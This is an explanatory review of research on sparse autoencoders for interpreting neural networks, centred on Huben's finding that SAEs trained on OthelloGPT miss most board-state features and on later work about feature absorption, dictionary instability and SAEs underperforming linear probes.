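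In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) compared SAE features with a much longer list of possible meanings. The model had six layers and played on a 6×6 board. Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the model's move predictions, and replacing the activations with the SAE's output left legal-move accuracy at 99.3 to 99.6%, compared with 99.62% originally. This result makes it unlikely that the SAEs had lost the information the model needed. Bloom had asked Huben for this kind of check.

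Zhang then tried to use about 700 yes-or-no facts, including the contents of squares, recent moves and flipped discs, to predict when each feature was active. The predictors were decision trees, which test a short series of facts and can therefore represent combinations of them. The trees matched 35.8% of the features almost exactly (F1 above 0.99) in the first layer and 6.8% in the last.

Many of the simple early features had rules such as "nobody has played on this square yet", which means that the square is empty. These resemble Huben's first nine matches. The accuracy of linear probes for the board rose from 79.0% in the first layer to 98.0% in the fifth, but the individual features became harder to describe. Only 10.2% of SAE features in the fifth layer followed a tree almost exactly.

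The decline is smaller under a looser standard, since 59% of the features in the fifth layer still had an F1 above 0.90. The scores also depend on Zhang's list of facts. Zhang estimated that the list had no suitable description for 13 to 20% of features, so some features that seem complicated may have simple meanings missing from the list.

The model's 192 directions for the board may share structure rather than being separate. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that splits each statement into a square and its contents. The probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of "empty", "own" and "enemy". It converts the model's activation into a matrix B and scores a statement as rᵀBf. Statements therefore share r if they are about the same square and f if they are about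 the same contents.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85%, so the division into squares and contents captures a real regularity. Cao and colleagues later trained the same kind of probe and got 99.2%, against 99.4% for a linear one. In the probe by Lee and colleagues, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares adjacent to it on the board. The share was much lower in control probes that did not use OthelloGPT's activations.

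Lee and colleagues also edited the board through each kind of probe, and both changed the model's moves with almost no errors, so intervention experiments can't show which description the model uses. The team do not claim that OthelloGPT itself separates squares from contents, and they had to know about this structure before they could look for it. They ask whether some SAE features might correspond to interactions between such parts. If so, neither a list of squares nor a list of groups would provide the right labels for interpreting those features.

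One of their controls suggests a way to tell how much of the mismatch between features and single squares comes from the model and how much from the SAE. They gave each of the 192 statements a random direction and represented each board as the sum of the 64 directions for its true statements. These artificial activations are therefore built from single statements. If an SAE trained on them still learned combinations, its training objective alone could account for much of the mismatch. If it recovered the single statements, the combinations in OthelloGPT would more likely come from the model.

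## What part does the result play in later doubts about sparse autoencoders?

Huben published his result on 5 March 2024 and presented it as the first evidence that SAEs can miss a concrete set of interesting, interpretable features. Within a year, other researchers had reported further problems with SAEs in language models. Some SAE features fail to activate on inputs they should detect, the features an SAE learns change with its dictionary size or random seed, and classifiers that use SAE features often perform worse than ordinary probes. Citations give little sign that Huben's result prompted this later work.

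### Features that stay silent when they should be active

Huben called the board-state features "called-shot" features because he had named them before looking for them. The first letters of words form a similar list for language models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, using the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared each probe with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. The SAEs came from a public collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. The SAEs' scores varied widely, but none matched the probes.

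The team also found a cause. One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. That feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it was about five times as active on that word, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Switching it off weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect.

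Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It comes from the same incentive that can merge Othello squares. On the word "short", one feature pointing along the sum of the two directions has a smaller L1 penalty than two separate features, and the reconstruction stays perfect as long as the general feature is off.

In a toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only if another was present, absorption appeared. It also appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

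Absorption could explain some of the missing board-state features. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "F4 holds the mover's disc" and another for "the mover's discs fill column F". The F4 feature could stay off whenever the column feature is on. If the F4 feature missed a fifth of the positions where the mover holds F4, its AUROC could not exceed Huben's threshold of 0.9.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. A move is legal only on an empty square, so features for legal moves could absorb features for empty squares. Yet all nine of Huben's original matches were for empty squares. He did not measure absorption, so how much of the shortfall it explains is unknown.

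Huben proposed a related check in June 2024, three months before the absorption paper. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, he discussed the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic had found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He suggested searching a large body of text for the bridge's name and counting how often the feature failed to activate on it. Anthropic had measured whether the text was relevant when a feature was active, but Huben wanted to know how likely an SAE was to have a feature for something important.

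### Dictionaries that change with size and random seed

In the same post, Huben checked whether features recur when an SAE gets larger. He took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for an SAE with about 1 million features, looked for counterparts among those it had listed for an SAE with 34 million, and found 7. One commenter bet that at least some of the missing features would turn up in the full 34-million-feature dictionary. Huben agreed that Anthropic's lists might not be exhaustive, which makes this a rough check.

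In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the directions of features instead of their descriptions. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They counted a feature in a larger SAE as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE, 657 were new compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding new features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information and had not just divided it up differently.

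Larger SAEs had a different problem, because some of their features were combinations of simpler ones. The team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The simpler parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

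These findings give both sides of the Othello debate some support. Small SAEs miss information, as Huben feared, and large SAEs learn combinations, as Bloom expected. But comparing SAEs with each other can't reveal a feature that all of them miss, while Huben's list could do so only if it included that feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs of the same size on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity within pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B.

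Even with nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of each one's features had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, so a single training run is likely to miss features that people could understand.

Huben's ten runs were more consistent, at least in that they kept finding the same squares and missing most of the others. His SAE was small and used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs for SAEs with either property.

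Consistent gaps are harder to repair than random ones because training several SAEs and pooling their features helps only if the runs miss different squares. Huben made this distinction in his June 2024 post, writing that finding a crucial safety feature might depend on the random seed or, worse, that the SAE might be "predisposed against finding it".

### Losing to ordinary probes

An SAE that misses some features could still be useful, so other researchers tested SAEs on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard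 methods that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly.

The researchers then imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data was slightly worse than without the SAE option. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. When the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression.

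An SAE could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. An SAE with a perfect feature for every Othello square would pass Huben's test but could at best tie with a near-perfect linear probe. If an SAE instead spread each square over 20 features, a classifier that combined those features might work well, even though the SAE would fail Huben's test. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues therefore matter most to someone who wants a good classifier, and are weaker evidence about whether SAE features are the units a model uses.

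In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would lower the priority of SAE research. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the decision as a response to studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better than the SAE at making a model's answers include them.

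### Is it fair to test for known concepts?

Peng and colleagues think these failures have a common explanation. In each task, the researcher already knows the concept and only needs to detect it or make the model express it, and there are many good ways to do that without an SAE. SAE features also cannot contain more information than the activations they come from, so a classifier that uses the activations directly has an advantage.

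They argue that SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts that the researcher could not have specified in advance. For example, one group used an SAE to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. Another group used a closely related method to study how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

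Huben knew all 192 statements in advance, but he gave none of them to the SAE. He used the labels only after training, to check what it had found. His experiment is therefore still a fair test of discovery by this standard, and he could count the misses because he already knew some of the answers.

Whether the misses matter depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what makes headlines popular needs only a few good ideas. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers can label the data directly for any concept an SAE suggests, then check whether the concept makes the right predictions. This exposes false leads but can't reveal concepts the SAE missed, which is a serious limitation for enumerative safety, where the absence of a dangerous feature from the list is supposed to be reassuring. One use Peng and colleagues propose is finding undesirable behaviours in language models.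 An SAE might well find some, but a model could still have undesirable behaviours if the SAE found none.

In another respect, Huben's count was harsh, because it left out the SAE feature that detected a column of white discs. Peng and colleagues value features like this one, which Huben had not thought to look for.

SAEs have also had some success with known concepts, which makes it hard to claim that they fail on such concepts in general. Peng and colleagues cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that SAEs are good for steering a model if researchers select the right features. Leask and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to recover a known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies which person in a sentence receives something.

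### How other researchers have cited the report

Chanin and colleagues, Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Peng and colleagues do not cite Huben's report. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that they knew of only two negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, one about separating geographic facts and one about removing knowledge of bioweapons. Huben's result would not have counted because he did not test a practical task.

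Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote both the absorption paper and the paper by Leask and colleagues, had argued with Huben about what the Othello result meant. He may have drawn on that discussion, but neither paper mentions it.

Two later papers on OthelloGPT cite the report, and both use it as evidence that SAEs work. Du and colleagues cite it as "Aizi (2024)", after Huben's username, among studies showing that SAEs can separate features for board states and moves. Cao and colleagues cite it in November 2026 to support the statement that SAEs recover board states. They credit the report to Huben and his four co-authors on the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, although his blog lists him as the only author.

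Huben's SAE did recover some features, so neither citation is quite wrong, but both leave out his main finding. Cao and colleagues also cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose board reconstruction scores support Cao and colleagues' statement much better than Huben's result does.

Du and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Huben's and also looked for a concept he had not included, disc stability. A disc is stable if neither player can flip it for the rest of the game. Most of the features that matched stability were in layers 2 to 4, close to where Huben had found his best results.

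Du and colleagues' labels make this finding hard to interpret. A disc in a corner is always stable, so any feature that detects a filled corner also detects stability there. They also counted every edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever its colour, but a black disc next to a white corner can still flip if white plays on its other side. They saw some variation between seeds and acknowledged that their "stability" features might represent simpler patterns of edges and corners.

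### Huben's later views and SAE research in 2026

In the comments on his *Research Report*, Huben wrote that SAEs had "a ton of promise" and that he hoped nobody would read the post as saying "we need to throw out SAEs and start over". He wanted researchers to use OthelloGPT to improve the method.

Three months later, he was more doubtful that SAEs could find specific features chosen in advance. He praised Anthropic for making SAEs work on a commercial model, but he saw ample evidence in its report that current SAEs could not do this reliably. He also worried about naming features after the examples that activate them most. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, he estimated that less than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were strong enough to fit its name. Such a feature can still be useful for steering, because researchers can set it to a very high value. But a "code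 error" feature with the same weakness would make a poor alarm, since a low threshold would cause false alarms and a high one would miss real errors.

One of Huben's co-authors on the 2023 paper replied that the Othello result did not show that SAEs miss relevant features, but did not explain why. The co-author also thought that SAEs find the features of whatever data they are trained on, so researchers who care about a feature should train them on many texts that contain it. Huben said this matched his intuition and asked whether anyone had tested it.

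Huben continued to work on SAEs, and in *SAEs you can See* he used them to sort points on a plane into visible clusters. He gave each SAE as many features as there were clusters and allowed only one feature to be active at a time. On two of his four artificial datasets, a typical run sorted the points almost perfectly. His attempt to infer the right number of features from the reconstruction error worked reasonably well on only one dataset. Clustering is an easier problem than Othello, because each point belongs to a single cluster, while 64 board-state features are true at once.

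Researchers were still using SAEs and studying their weaknesses in late 2026. The paper by Peng and colleagues appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and Cao and colleagues used SAEs to detect illegal Othello moves. The instability that Paulo and Belrose described was still a research topic in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* appeared.

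Another criticism concerns how features relate to each other. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire describe SAEs as "missing the bigger picture" because they split a model's representations into many separate directions. They developed an unsupervised method for finding geometric structure instead. Lee and colleagues found some structure of this kind in OthelloGPT, where neighboring squares tend to have similar vectors. Counting matches between single features and single squares, as Huben did, would not detect it.
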